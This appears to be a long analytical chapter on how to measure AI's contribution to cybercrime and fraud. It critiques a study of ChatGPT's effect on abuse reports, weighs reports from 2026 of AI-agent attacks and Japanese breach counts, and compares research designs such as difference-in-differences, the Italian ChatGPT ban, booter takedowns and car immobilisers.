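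FTX is a much weaker explanation for the jump in AbuseIPDB reports, most of which have nothing to do with cryptocurrency. The best argument for a shared cause such as ChatGPT is that both series jumped.

Growth in the number of people reporting could affect both websites, though. Organisations can set up their security systems to report to AbuseIPDB automatically. If a security company connected 1,000 customers that each reported 1,120 addresses a week, the whole jump would appear without any extra attacks. Luu and Samuel observe that the weekly counts fluctuated far more after the release. Bursts of attacks could explain this, but so could a few very large reporters joining and leaving. The jump on Chainabuse is about 100 reports a day worldwide, which might come from a link on one popular exchange's help page.

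The speed of the change is another reason to doubt that ChatGPT caused it. Offenders need time to try a tool, fit it into their methods and find victims, so we would expect growth to speed up over several months as they took up ChatGPT. AbuseIPDB instead shows an immediate jump followed by a slight decline. Much of the abuse reported there comes from automated programs, and OpenAI did not let other programs connect to ChatGPT's model until March 2023. The study of cybercrime forums described earlier found little disruption even by the end of 2025.

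Luu and Samuel advise caution about cause and effect. They note that a control series, a second set of counts that the event should not affect, can help rule out other explanations, but they did not use one. On AbuseIPDB, the control could have been reports of a type of attack that simple scripts had automated years before, where a chatbot could add little. New users would increase reports of every type, while ChatGPT would mainly increase reports of the types it helped with. Difference-in-differences compares the change in the control series with the change in the types ChatGPT could help with.

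Separate counts for each country would have helped too. Luu and Samuel analysed one worldwide total per website, so their results would be the same whether the rise occurred in 100 countries or came mainly from one. Their study uses hundreds of millions of reports, but without a control series it is weak evidence that ChatGPT increased cybercrime.

### What agencies reported in autumn 2026

Four years later, security agencies described a rise in attacks that used AI agents, programs that carry out many steps without a person directing each one. Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" since September. Attackers were misusing software designed for authorised tests of an organisation's defences, combining it with cheap open models or illegally resold access to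 commercial ones.

According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC named Artex as the main program of this kind attracting attention. Artex was reportedly also behind an attack on the European Commission.

On 5 December the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns against organisations worldwide "since at least October 2026". The American cybersecurity agency, CISA, had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, according to Skinner (2026) in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. The FBI also named Artex and published 102 internet addresses and other traces to help defenders recognise it, as Constantin (2026) reports in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*.

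Johnson describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which an AI agent found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes of receiving very basic instructions. *Puluhan Juta Data Pelanggan Bocor di Jepang, AI Disorot* (Jumali, October 2026) reports on attacks in both Japan and South Korea and highlights AI's possible role.

These accounts don't include the number of attacks in Britain, the United States or South Korea. Japan has monthly figures, because companies there must report breaches of personal data to a regulator. The table shows how many reports of unauthorised access Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission received directly.

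| Period in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | Reports affecting more than 1 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 6 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 0 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 1 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 2 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 5 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 5 |
| 1 to 16 October | 830 | 51.9 | 22 |

A straight line through the April to September counts predicts about 157 reports for the first 16 days of October, less than a fifth of the actual number. Continued growth at September's faster rate of 29 per cent a month would have produced about 200. The break in the trend is clear either way, but its cause is less clear, because no single event like ChatGPT's release fixes the date in advance. Anyone who looks for a cause after finding the jump will probably find several candidates in early October.

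The evidence that attackers in Japan used AI is weak. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) says many of the breaches "are thought" to involve AI tools. Japan's National Cybersecurity Office called AI use a possibility, according to ScanNetSecurity's *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ 標的調査や侵害にAI使用の可能性* (2026). Britain and the United States have better evidence of AI use but published no counts, so none of this evidence shows how much AI-enabled crime increased.

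### One attack, many reports

The jump in Japan's breach reports also exaggerates the increase in attacks. When a company hires a contractor to handle its customers' data, both may report the same breach. An attack on one contractor with hundreds of clients can therefore produce hundreds of reports.

This kind of breach became more common just as the reports jumped. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes a survey by MM Research Institute, which found fewer than 10 breaches a month at business cloud providers until the summer. The number surged from October, reaching 52 in November, out of 237 breaches of all kinds. On 13 November, an attack on one service run by the company Plaid affected about 2,200 companies. If each filed a report, that attack alone would produce more reports than the regulator received between April and mid-October.

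Shared suppliers would explain the whole October jump only if they accounted for about 670 of the 830 reports, which is possible after an attack on the scale of Plaid's. If they accounted for 500, the other 330 would still come to about 21 a day, twice September's rate.

A separate count also points to a real increase during the year. Tokyo Shoko Research, a company that collects business data, found that Japan's listed companies and their subsidiaries had announced a record number of personal data leaks and losses in 2026 by the end of October. The count leaves out unlisted firms and public bodies.

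A measure of harm should count everyone whose data an attack exposed, however many companies held it. But the number of reports would be a poor estimate of how much more productive AI had made attackers, because an offender who breached one large supplier without AI could add more reports than one who breached fifty small firms with AI.

### How much does the timing rule out?

Unrelated local causes can't easily explain a rise in Britain, Japan and the United States within about two months. For example, Japanese companies' reliance on shared suppliers could affect the size of Japan's rise, but it would not produce one in Britain.

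A rise in many countries at once is weaker evidence if someone chose the countries because attacks had risen there. Suppose one country in ten has a surge in attacks in any three-month period for purely local reasons. About 19 of the world's roughly 190 countries would then have a surge in each period, and a journalist could present several of them as a global wave. To avoid this, researchers would have to choose the countries beforehand and include those where attacks did not rise.

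The warnings are also not independent. The FBI and CISA co-signed the British advisory, and the agencies regularly share information. Martin (2026) notes in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned in June that AI would transform cyberattacks within months. Investigators who expect AI-assisted attacks may recognise more of them.

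A common cause is still more likely than a coincidence, especially since British and American investigators both identified Artex. The dates give some indication of what that cause was.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July to September | Reports of breaches rise each month in Japan |
| September | The rise in AI-assisted attacks begins, according to the NCSC |
| 1 to 16 October | Japan's regulator receives 830 reports |
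| 7 October | The regulator issues a public warning |
| 21 October | PHP's developers release emergency fixes |
| 3 November | British officials say exploitation has not risen to match the number of flaws found |
| 24 November | The NCSC announces the marked rise |
| 5 December | The FBI issues its warning |

### Shared software flaws

A flaw in widely used software can expose organisations in many countries on the same day. PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70 per cent of websites, received fixes for two critical flaws on 21 October (The Next Web, *PHP rushes out emergency patches...*, October 2026). These flaws are a poor explanation for the start of the rise, because the Japanese count ends five days before the fixes and the British rise began in September.

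According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026), word of the flaws leaked before the fixes, so someone could have used them earlier. But SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026) reported successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers and no mass exploitation by 26 October. The flaws could have added to attacks in November.

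The problem is wider than PHP. Large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and developers of Linux, the operating system behind much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand in one month. A published fix can also help attackers find the flaw in systems whose owners have not yet installed it. If this drove the rise, attacks on each product should increase soon after its fix is published and then fall as more organisations install the update.

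AI could help cause such attacks even if no attacker used it. Security researchers found the PHP flaws during audits with AI models. An offender could learn of a flaw from the fix and exploit it without using AI, causing harm that AI had indirectly made possible. This would not be uplift as defined here, because AI would have changed public knowledge of the defences without helping the offender directly.

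The NCSC's account supports the view that something changed on the attackers' side. It said that none of the weaknesses in the attacks it had seen were new and that organisations should have fixed them sooner. Since the weaknesses had existed for years, they cannot by themselves explain why attacks rose in September, but attackers may have gained an easier way to find and exploit them.

### Cheaper access and greater attention

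If cheaper access caused the rise, AI did provide uplift, but the newest models may have contributed little of it. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike told a conference in November that many attackers used older models, including DeepSeek's, whose safeguards are easy to overcome. Those models were available before September, so their capabilities alone do not explain the timing. Lower prices, a new supply of resold access or the spread of Artex would explain it better.

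Researchers could distinguish these explanations by tracking resellers' prices and when Artex first appears in each country's incidents. If prices drove the attacks, attacks should rise among users of many different programs. If Artex was the main cause, they should rise first in the countries where its traces appear. The answer would matter for policy because tighter controls on the latest models would do little about attacks that use older ones.

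Greater attention is the hardest cause to separate from more crime, because it can lead people both to find more breaches and to suspect more often that AI was involved. Japan's regulator published its warning, *「大規模な漏えい等事案を踏まえた対応について（注意喚起）」の公表* (2026), on 7 October, near the middle of the 16 days with 830 reports. *Japan steps up warnings as cyberattacks expose millions of records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by 12 October members of the ruling party were speaking of "a state of emergency in cyber space". Companies that checked their systems in response may have found breaches from months before.

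Attention does not easily explain the steady growth from July to September, before the warning. It also does not easily explain the sharper rise in the largest breaches, which companies are less likely to overlook. Daily reports of breaches affecting more than a million people rose about eightfold between September and early October, compared with fivefold for all reports. However, even large thefts can go unnoticed for months, and several of these reports may concern the same attack. Daily figures would show whether reports jumped before or after 7 October. The dates of the break-ins would be more useful, because greater attention can lead companies to discover old breaches without affecting when they happened.

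The British dates show how late an official warning can come. On 3 November, experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly found flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC said AI-assisted attacks had been rising since September. These statements may both be accurate if attacks rose more slowly than discoveries, or if investigators needed several weeks to recognise the rise. Either way, a researcher who dated the rise from the announcement would place its start at least seven weeks too late.

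AI probably added to the attacks in autumn 2026. The evidence is stronger than for November 2022, because investigators found AI tools in use rather than inferring AI's role from timing alone. But the NCSC said that these tools gave a typical attacker "no new capability", and that their advantages were speed, persistence and low cost. Some of the attacks would therefore have happened without them, and no agency has published an estimate of how many.

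## How can comparisons between countries separate better tools from easier targets?

In autumn 2026, no agency could say how many of the AI-assisted attacks would have happened without AI. Figures from a single country rarely show this, because better tools, more reachable victims and better record-keeping all raise the same total. Comparing two countries can remove the effects of some of these causes, provided the causes changed equally in both.

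### What recorded harm consists of

For one type of crime in one year:

recorded harm = attempts × success rate × loss per success × share recorded

If offenders make 10,000 attempts, 1 per cent succeed and each success costs the victim $1,000, the harm is $100,000. If 40 per cent of that harm is recorded, the total in the statistics is $40,000. This calculation is close to the risk model of Murray and colleagues, but it includes the number of offenders in the count of attempts and adds the share of harm recorded.

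Better tools and easier targets can each change every factor.

| Factor | How better tools could change it | What else could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | One worker can write to more people | More people open payment accounts |
| Success rate | Voices and messages become more convincing | A bank drops a payment check |
| Loss per success | The offender keeps a deception going for longer | Banks raise their transfer limits |
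| Share recorded | Victims notice fewer of the better fakes | Police open an online reporting form |

A bank that finds the success rate of phone fraud against it has doubled still has to find out whether the callers improved or its checks got worse.

### Difference-in-differences

Difference-in-differences compares the change in an affected country with the change over the same period in an unaffected one, which serves as the counterfactual. The countries can start at different levels, but the method assumes that they would have changed in the same way if neither had been affected. Researchers usually check whether the countries moved together beforehand. If they did, the assumption is more plausible but still unproven.

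Recorded harm is the product of several factors, so comparing growth ratios makes more sense than subtracting totals. If losses rose from 1,000 to 1,500 in a large country, we would expect a small country that started at 100 to reach 150, not 600.

In an invented example, recorded losses rise from 100 to 240 in country A and from 100 to 150 in country B. Recording improves by a factor of 1.2 in both. Exposure, the number of potential victims, grows by a factor of 1.3 in A only.

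| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in recorded losses | 2.40 | 1.50 |
| After dividing by better recording (1.2) | 2.00 | 1.25 |
| After dividing by greater exposure (1.3 in A) | 1.54 | 1.25 |

The remaining ratio is 1.54 ÷ 1.25, or about 1.23. If greater exposure were the only reason A grew more than B, A would have recorded 195 instead of 240. The difference of 45 is A's extra uplift, if nothing else differed between them.

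That may be only part of A's uplift. If AI caused all of the remaining growth in B, it raised harm by 25 per cent in B and 54 per cent in A. If AI had no effect in B, and harm there grew for some other reason that A shared, AI raised harm in A by only 23 per cent. The comparison gives 1.23 in both cases because anything that multiplies harm equally in both countries cancels out. Offenders in almost every country can now use AI, so a comparison between countries will nearly always leave out the uplift they share. An experiment could help to estimate this shared uplift. If a trial showed that AI raised success by 25 per cent everywhere, A's total uplift would be 1.25 × 1.23, or 1.54.

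The result is also sensitive to the corrections. If exposure in A had grown by a factor of 1.5 instead of 1.3, the ratio would be 1.07. If recording had improved by a factor of 1.5 in A but still 1.2 in B, the ratio would be 0.98 and the extra uplift would disappear. A single police training course in A could account for that difference in recording.

### Why the causes have no unique shares

Even with perfect data, we could not say what percentage of an increase in harm to assign to AI. Suppose better tools and greater exposure each double harm from a base of 100. Either change alone would add 100, but both together would add 300. The extra 100 cannot be assigned to either cause alone, because it comes from better-equipped offenders reaching the additional victims.

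If we introduce the tools first in the calculation, they account for 100 and exposure for 200. If we introduce exposure first, the figures swap. Splitting the shared part equally gives 150 each, but this is a convention that no evidence could confirm.

With the larger victim pool, removing AI would reduce harm from 400 to 200, so uplift is 200. Undoing the growth in exposure would also reduce harm by 200. Each figure correctly measures the gain from removing one cause, but they add up to 400, which is more than the whole increase. Murray and colleagues report that all four of their inputs contribute to AI's effect across the different kinds of attack, and that none plays the key role. Those inputs also multiply, so their exact shares would depend on the rule for dividing the effect they produce jointly.

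### Is a fallen language barrier a better tool or a larger victim pool?

When a model lets an offender write good Finnish, the offender can target more Finns. This counts as a better tool under the definition of uplift, even though it also enlarges the pool of potential victims, because the Finns have the same money, phones and banks as before and only the offender's abilities have changed. If Finns instead started using translation software to shop on foreign websites and met more fraudsters there, the change would be in the targets, and harm would rise even if the offenders used no AI.

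Dividing by 1.3 is correct if exposure in country A grew because more people opened instant-payment accounts. But if researchers measured exposure by counting people who had received a fraudulent message, and AI translation caused the whole increase, dividing by 1.3 would remove part of the effect they were looking for. A's extra uplift would then be 1.6 instead of 1.23. Researchers therefore need to measure exposure using something that offenders' use of AI does not change, such as the number of payment accounts.

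The language barrier also fell at different times for different languages. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) analysed conversations with a free chatbot and found English over-represented in places where the models of the time handled the main languages poorly. Researchers would therefore need to test when models became fluent in each language, rather than use ChatGPT's release date for all of them. Schooling was the most common use in most countries, particularly low-income ones, so a country's total AI use is a poor measure of how much its offenders use AI.

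### Comparing countries that had different barriers

If language used to keep foreign offenders out, losses should have grown more in countries whose languages few of them could write. *AI-Assisted Writing is Growing Fastest among Less Established Scientists* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) applied the same reasoning to science, estimating the share of AI-generated sentences in more than two million biomedical papers from 2021 to 2024. After ChatGPT's release, the share rose from 3.8 to 19.3 per cent in papers from non-English-speaking countries and from 5.7 to 17.1 per cent in papers from English-speaking ones.

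After adjusting for other differences, the share of AI-generated text rose by an average of 2 percentage points more in non-English-speaking countries than in English-speaking ones. The increase was 10.2 points in China but 3.5 in the Netherlands, where adults speak English much better. This supports the idea that people adopt AI most where it removes an obstacle. But the method measures only the difference between the two groups, so it leaves out most of the growth in English-speaking countries, where the share tripled.

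The method attributed to AI about 4 to 6 per cent of sentences from before ChatGPT existed, and most of that is probably error. A constant error cancels out in the comparison, as constant under-recording of fraud would. But the study measured AI use, which was associated with only slightly more publications. Likewise, AI-written scam messages could become common in a country without a matching rise in losses.

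For fraud, the relevant barrier is the victims' language. Comparing countries by language doesn't depend on anyone losing access to AI, so evasion and open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves, barely weaken it. They only make the date AI arrived less clear. The bigger problem is that language is correlated with wealth and payment habits. In the twelve-country survey, victims in poorer countries were more likely to meet scammers on messaging apps and pay by phone, so fraud there could have grown faster for reasons unrelated to translation.

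### What happened when Italy blocked ChatGPT?

A sudden loss of access to AI should show its effect in reverse. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns at the start of April 2023, and access returned late that month. Two groups of economists used the ban to study programmers' productivity on GitHub, a site where people store and share code, but neither group studied crime.

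*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compared more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over four working days on either side of Italy's ChatGPT ban. It found no clear overall effect on output. Less experienced Italian users became more productive, with a roughly 10 per cent higher chance of recording any output in the first two working days of the ban. One possible reason is that ChatGPT's faulty answers had been slowing them down.

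*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for sixteen weeks and found that Italians' output fell by 6.4 per cent during the ban. Output fell by 15.2 per cent among the newest users but did not change significantly among more experienced ones.

Bonabi and colleagues argue that Kreitmeir and Raschky's earlier study was too short to detect longer-term effects. That can't be the whole explanation, because Bonabi and colleagues found output already 7.9 per cent lower in the first week, which includes the four days that Kreitmeir and Raschky examined. The choice of countries and the measure may also matter. Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly recorded whether someone did anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted how much they did.

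The two studies also differ on which substitutes were available. Bonabi and colleagues write that no rival general-purpose model was publicly available in these countries at the time, but Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Claude and Bard remained accessible. Both studies report that the coding assistant GitHub Copilot still worked.

Some Italians got round the block. Searches for VPNs, which make a user appear to be in another country, jumped within days, as did use of the anonymity network Tor. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), an earlier version of Kreitmeir and Raschky's paper, reported a large but brief fall in output and attributed the recovery to this evasion. Bonabi and colleagues tried to exclude the effect of evasion by analysing the first week separately, assuming few people would have had a VPN by then. This check is weak because VPN searches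 jumped during that week.

Evasion would be a greater problem in a study of crime. Many employers forbid VPNs on work computers, but fraudsters face no such rule. In the earlier example of a country that loses money mostly to groups abroad, a ban that every local offender obeyed revealed only $10 million of the $50 million uplift. If half of those offenders evaded the ban, it would reveal only $5 million.

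Open-weight models weaken the design further, because nobody can withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. Suppose a group takes $300,000 with a leading commercial model, $250,000 with an open one and $100,000 without AI. If the commercial model is blocked, the group can switch to the open one and take only $50,000 less, so the experiment would measure the commercial model's advantage over the open one instead of the $200,000 that AI adds.

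### Closing services that sell attacks

A closer precedent comes from crime. "Booters" are websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it stops working. They let people without technical skill attack others, so closing them removes a criminal tool much as a ban removes a chatbot. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) estimated that a police operation in December 2018 reduced attacks worldwide by 32 per cent for ten weeks. The reduction was 49 per cent for targets in the United States but only 1 per cent for those in France, which is indistinguishable from no effect. France has a large French-language market for these services, which may have protected its customers from the disruption.

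The recovery involved both evasion and displacement. One of the closed booters returned in March under a similar name. From then on, the booters' own attack counts kept rising, while the researchers' sensors showed little growth. Collier and colleagues believe offenders had moved to a kind of attack that the sensors did not record. A study using only the sensors would have overestimated the lasting benefit of the closures.

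Offenders seem to have become quicker at recovering since then. *Assessing the Aftermath* found that more than half of the sites seized in the first wave of another international operation, which began in December 2022, returned, and that the median time to return was one day. If criminals replaced a blocked AI service that quickly, monthly crime figures would show almost no effect from the block.

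### Changing the defences: car theft in seven nations

Researchers can study what happens when a defence changes while AI stays available. Japan's login rules are one example. The best evidence across countries is on electronic immobilisers, which stop a car from starting without its key.

*Reducing criminal opportunity* (Morgan, Shaw and colleagues, 2016) compared police records from seven nations. Immobilisers appeared in all seven at about the same time but spread at different speeds, partly because laws differed. The European Union required them on new cars from 1998, Australia from 2001 and Canada from 2007, while the United States never did. The last column below, calculated from the Home Office figures, shows how much further vehicle theft fell than burglary.

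| | Half of vehicles protected by | Vehicle theft, five years before | Vehicle theft, five years after | Burglary, five years after | Extra fall in vehicle theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | 2000 | −33% | −41% | −29% | 17% |
| Scotland | 2000 | −31% | −35% | −33% | 3% |
| Netherlands | 2000 | −5% | −44% | +5% | 47% |
| Sweden | 2000 | +9% | −39% | −16% | 27% |
| Australia | 2000 | +9% | −46% | −40% | 10% |
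| United States | 2006 | −2% | −34% | −4% | 31% |
| Canada | 2006 | −6% | −46% | −24% | 29% |

Theft trends differed widely before the halfway point, but thefts then fell by 34 to 46 per cent everywhere. They fell later in North America, where the devices had spread more slowly. A general decline in crime would not easily explain that delay.

The dates are less certain than they appear in the table. Two other groups of researchers estimated that only about 30 per cent of American cars had immobilisers even in 2010. If they are right, American thefts fell well before half of the cars were protected. The seven countries also provide effectively only two dates to compare.

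The benefit came late because thieves turned to older cars, and Australian thefts kept rising until 2001, while there were still plenty of unprotected cars. Some of the remaining offenders broke into houses to steal car keys. A country that introduces a payment check at half of its banks could likewise see little change in total fraud until the other banks follow.

This design measures the effect of the defence and the extent to which harm depends on easy targets. To learn about AI from it, researchers would have to compare the defence's effect before and after offenders began using AI. If a payment check now stops a smaller share of fraudulent transfers than it used to, AI may be the reason.

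### Using another offence as the comparison

The burglary column shows why it helps to compare vehicle theft with a second type of crime. Vehicle theft alone suggests that immobilisers worked about equally well everywhere, but the fall in vehicle theft relative to burglary ranges from 3 per cent in Scotland to 47 per cent in the Netherlands. When Morgan and colleagues used burglary to estimate what would have happened in England and Wales without immobilisers, they attributed 23 per cent of the fall in vehicle theft to the devices. A second method gave a higher figure, and they concluded that the true share was between a quarter and a half.

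To measure AI's effect, researchers could compare romance scams, which depend on long conversations, with purchases on stolen physical cards, which a chatbot does little to help. The card purchases would serve as the control series that Luu and Samuel lacked. If victims in a country become more willing to report every kind of fraud, that change cancels out of the comparison. Researchers could then repeat the comparison in several countries to see whether the gap between the two offences grew more where language had been a stronger barrier.

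Displacement between the two offences can create a false effect. Suppose each costs victims $100 million, and offenders responsible for $20 million of the card fraud switch to romance scams. Losses become $120 million for romance scams and $80 million for card fraud, so romance scams appear to have grown by 50 per cent relative to card fraud, although total harm hasn't changed. Car-key burglaries cause a similar distortion because police record them as burglaries, which raises the comparison series.

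Publicity can also affect the reporting of just one offence. If the news is full of AI romance scams, victims may report those more often without reporting more card fraud. As models improve, it will also become harder to find offences that AI does not help with.

### Pairs of countries and language distance

The most informative comparison would track harm from each offender country to each victim country, to see whether it grew most between countries with very different languages. Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu (2018) did this for legal trade in *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?*, which studied eBay's introduction of its own translation system for Spanish-speaking Latin America in May 2014. The system was only moderately better than Microsoft's Bing Translator, which it replaced. In a test on common searches, experts accepted 91.4 per cent of its translations, compared with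 84.4 per cent of Bing's.

The quantity of goods that Americans sold to those countries on eBay rose by 17.5 to 20.9 per cent relative to sales to other countries. Measured in dollars, the rise was 13.1 to 17.0 per cent. In the journal version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the increase in exports at 10.9 per cent. They calculated that this is equivalent to making the world 26 per cent smaller, according to MIT News' *When machine learning packs an economic punch*.

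The economists allowed for the possibility that American sellers had diverted goods from China to Mexico, which would have reduced sales to China and made the comparison exaggerate the effect. The same problem would arise with fraud. They therefore ran a second comparison with all American exports to the same Latin American countries, a total far too large for eBay to influence. This comparison gave an increase of 11.8 to 13.3 per cent. They also left the Russian launch out of their main analysis because it came just before the annexation of Crimea and the resulting sanctions.

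The increase was larger for items with longer titles and for less experienced buyers, as we would expect if translation caused it. A study of fraud could similarly test whether scams that need more writing grew more. But Brynjolfsson warned against generalising, because eBay's customers did not have to change anything to benefit from the new system. A fraud group that can now write in a new language still needs local bank accounts and phone numbers.

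Comparing pairs cancels out many local changes. In this invented example, each figure is the factor by which recorded losses grew after models became fluent in both languages.

| | Spanish-speaking victims | Finnish-speaking victims |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish-speaking offenders | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Finnish-speaking offenders | 3.0 | 1.2 |

Multiplying the two figures for fraud across languages gives 7.2, and multiplying the two for fraud within a language gives 1.8. The ratio of these products is 4, which includes the effect of crossing the language barrier twice, so the effect of one crossing is the square root, 2. AI has doubled fraud across languages relative to fraud within a language. If Finnish police had recorded half as many cases, both figures in the Finnish-speaking victims' column would halve and the answer would still be 2. A crackdown that reduced all fraud by Spanish-speaking offenders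 by the same proportion wouldn't change the answer either.

This comparison is difficult because victims seldom know where the offender is. Researchers can't reliably infer the location from the language of the message, because AI changes which languages offenders can write in. Displacement also remains a problem. If offenders stop targeting people who share their language in order to pursue foreigners, losses from same-language crime would fall.

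### Many records, few countries

The Italian studies covered tens of thousands of people but only one country with a ban. If something else happened in Italy that week, it could have affected all the Italian users, and studying more of them would not separate its effect from the ban's. Kreitmeir and Raschky tested for this by pretending that the ban had happened on other dates, and found little effect on those dates.

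If researchers compare one country affected by a ban with three unaffected countries, the affected country has a one-in-four chance of showing the largest change even if the ban did nothing. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent requires 19 comparison countries, so researchers could do this for fraud only if about twenty countries recorded it in similar ways.

Research on police advertising shows how a result from two countries can weaken when more countries are added. In late 2017 Britain's National Crime Agency began showing adverts to people who searched for booters, which are services that sell denial-of-service attacks. The adverts warned that these attacks are illegal. Collier and colleagues compared attacks on British and American targets, using an index set to 100 in June 2016. During 2017 the trend had a slope of 3.2 in Britain and 5.3 in the United States. While the adverts ran, the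 British slope fell to −0.1 and the American slope rose to 6.8. Collier and colleagues concluded that the adverts had clearly reduced attacks, although attacks had been growing at different rates in the two countries beforehand.

*The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023) compared six European countries that had ad campaigns against DDoS attacks with six countries that had none. The data covered more than two million attacks, but the results were mixed and did not clearly show a reduction. The location of offenders may be part of the reason. In the records of one booter, a DDoS-for-hire service, only 48 per cent of attacks on Dutch targets came from the Netherlands, so adverts shown to Dutch users could not have reached the people behind the rest.

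### Why rare catastrophes leave too few events

None of these designs works for catastrophic misuse, such as an attack that kills thousands of people. Suppose such an attack happens somewhere in the world once every 50 years without AI, and AI doubles the rate. Over ten years, the chance of no attack would be 82 per cent without AI and 67 per cent with it. A decade without an attack is the most likely outcome in both cases and provides almost no evidence about uplift.

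Even if we knew the exact rate of attacks without AI, reliably detecting a doubling would take about 500 years, long enough to expect about ten attacks at that original rate. Dividing the attacks among countries would leave most countries with none, and a disaster such as a pandemic would spread to the countries meant for comparison. Researchers therefore have to rely on tests of what models can do and on less serious events, such as failed attempts, whose relation to the worst cases is uncertain.

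### Which designs are most useful?

The table ranks the five designs by how well they could separate AI's effect from changes in targets and recording if the data existed.

| Rank | Design | Data needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pairs of offender and victim countries | Monthly losses for each pair, with offenders located through traced payments, seized records or AI companies' logs | Few cases have a reliable location |
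| 2 | Offences that AI helps and offences it does not | Monthly losses by type of fraud, with the same definitions in several countries | Offenders switch between offences |
| 3 | Countries with different prior barriers | Comparable losses from about twenty countries since before 2023, and the date models became fluent in each language | Language is tied up with income and payment habits |
| 4 | Changes in defences | The date and coverage of each new defence, and separate losses for protected and unprotected accounts | It measures the defence directly and AI only indirectly |
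| 5 | Sudden loss of AI access | Offenders' locations, and their use of the blocked service and its substitutes | Evasion and open-weight models |

Comparing offences is the most practical place to start. A banking group that operates in several countries already holds records of disputed payments and can classify them by the same rules everywhere. Those records do not depend on whether police recognise that AI was used, but they leave out victims who never tell their bank.
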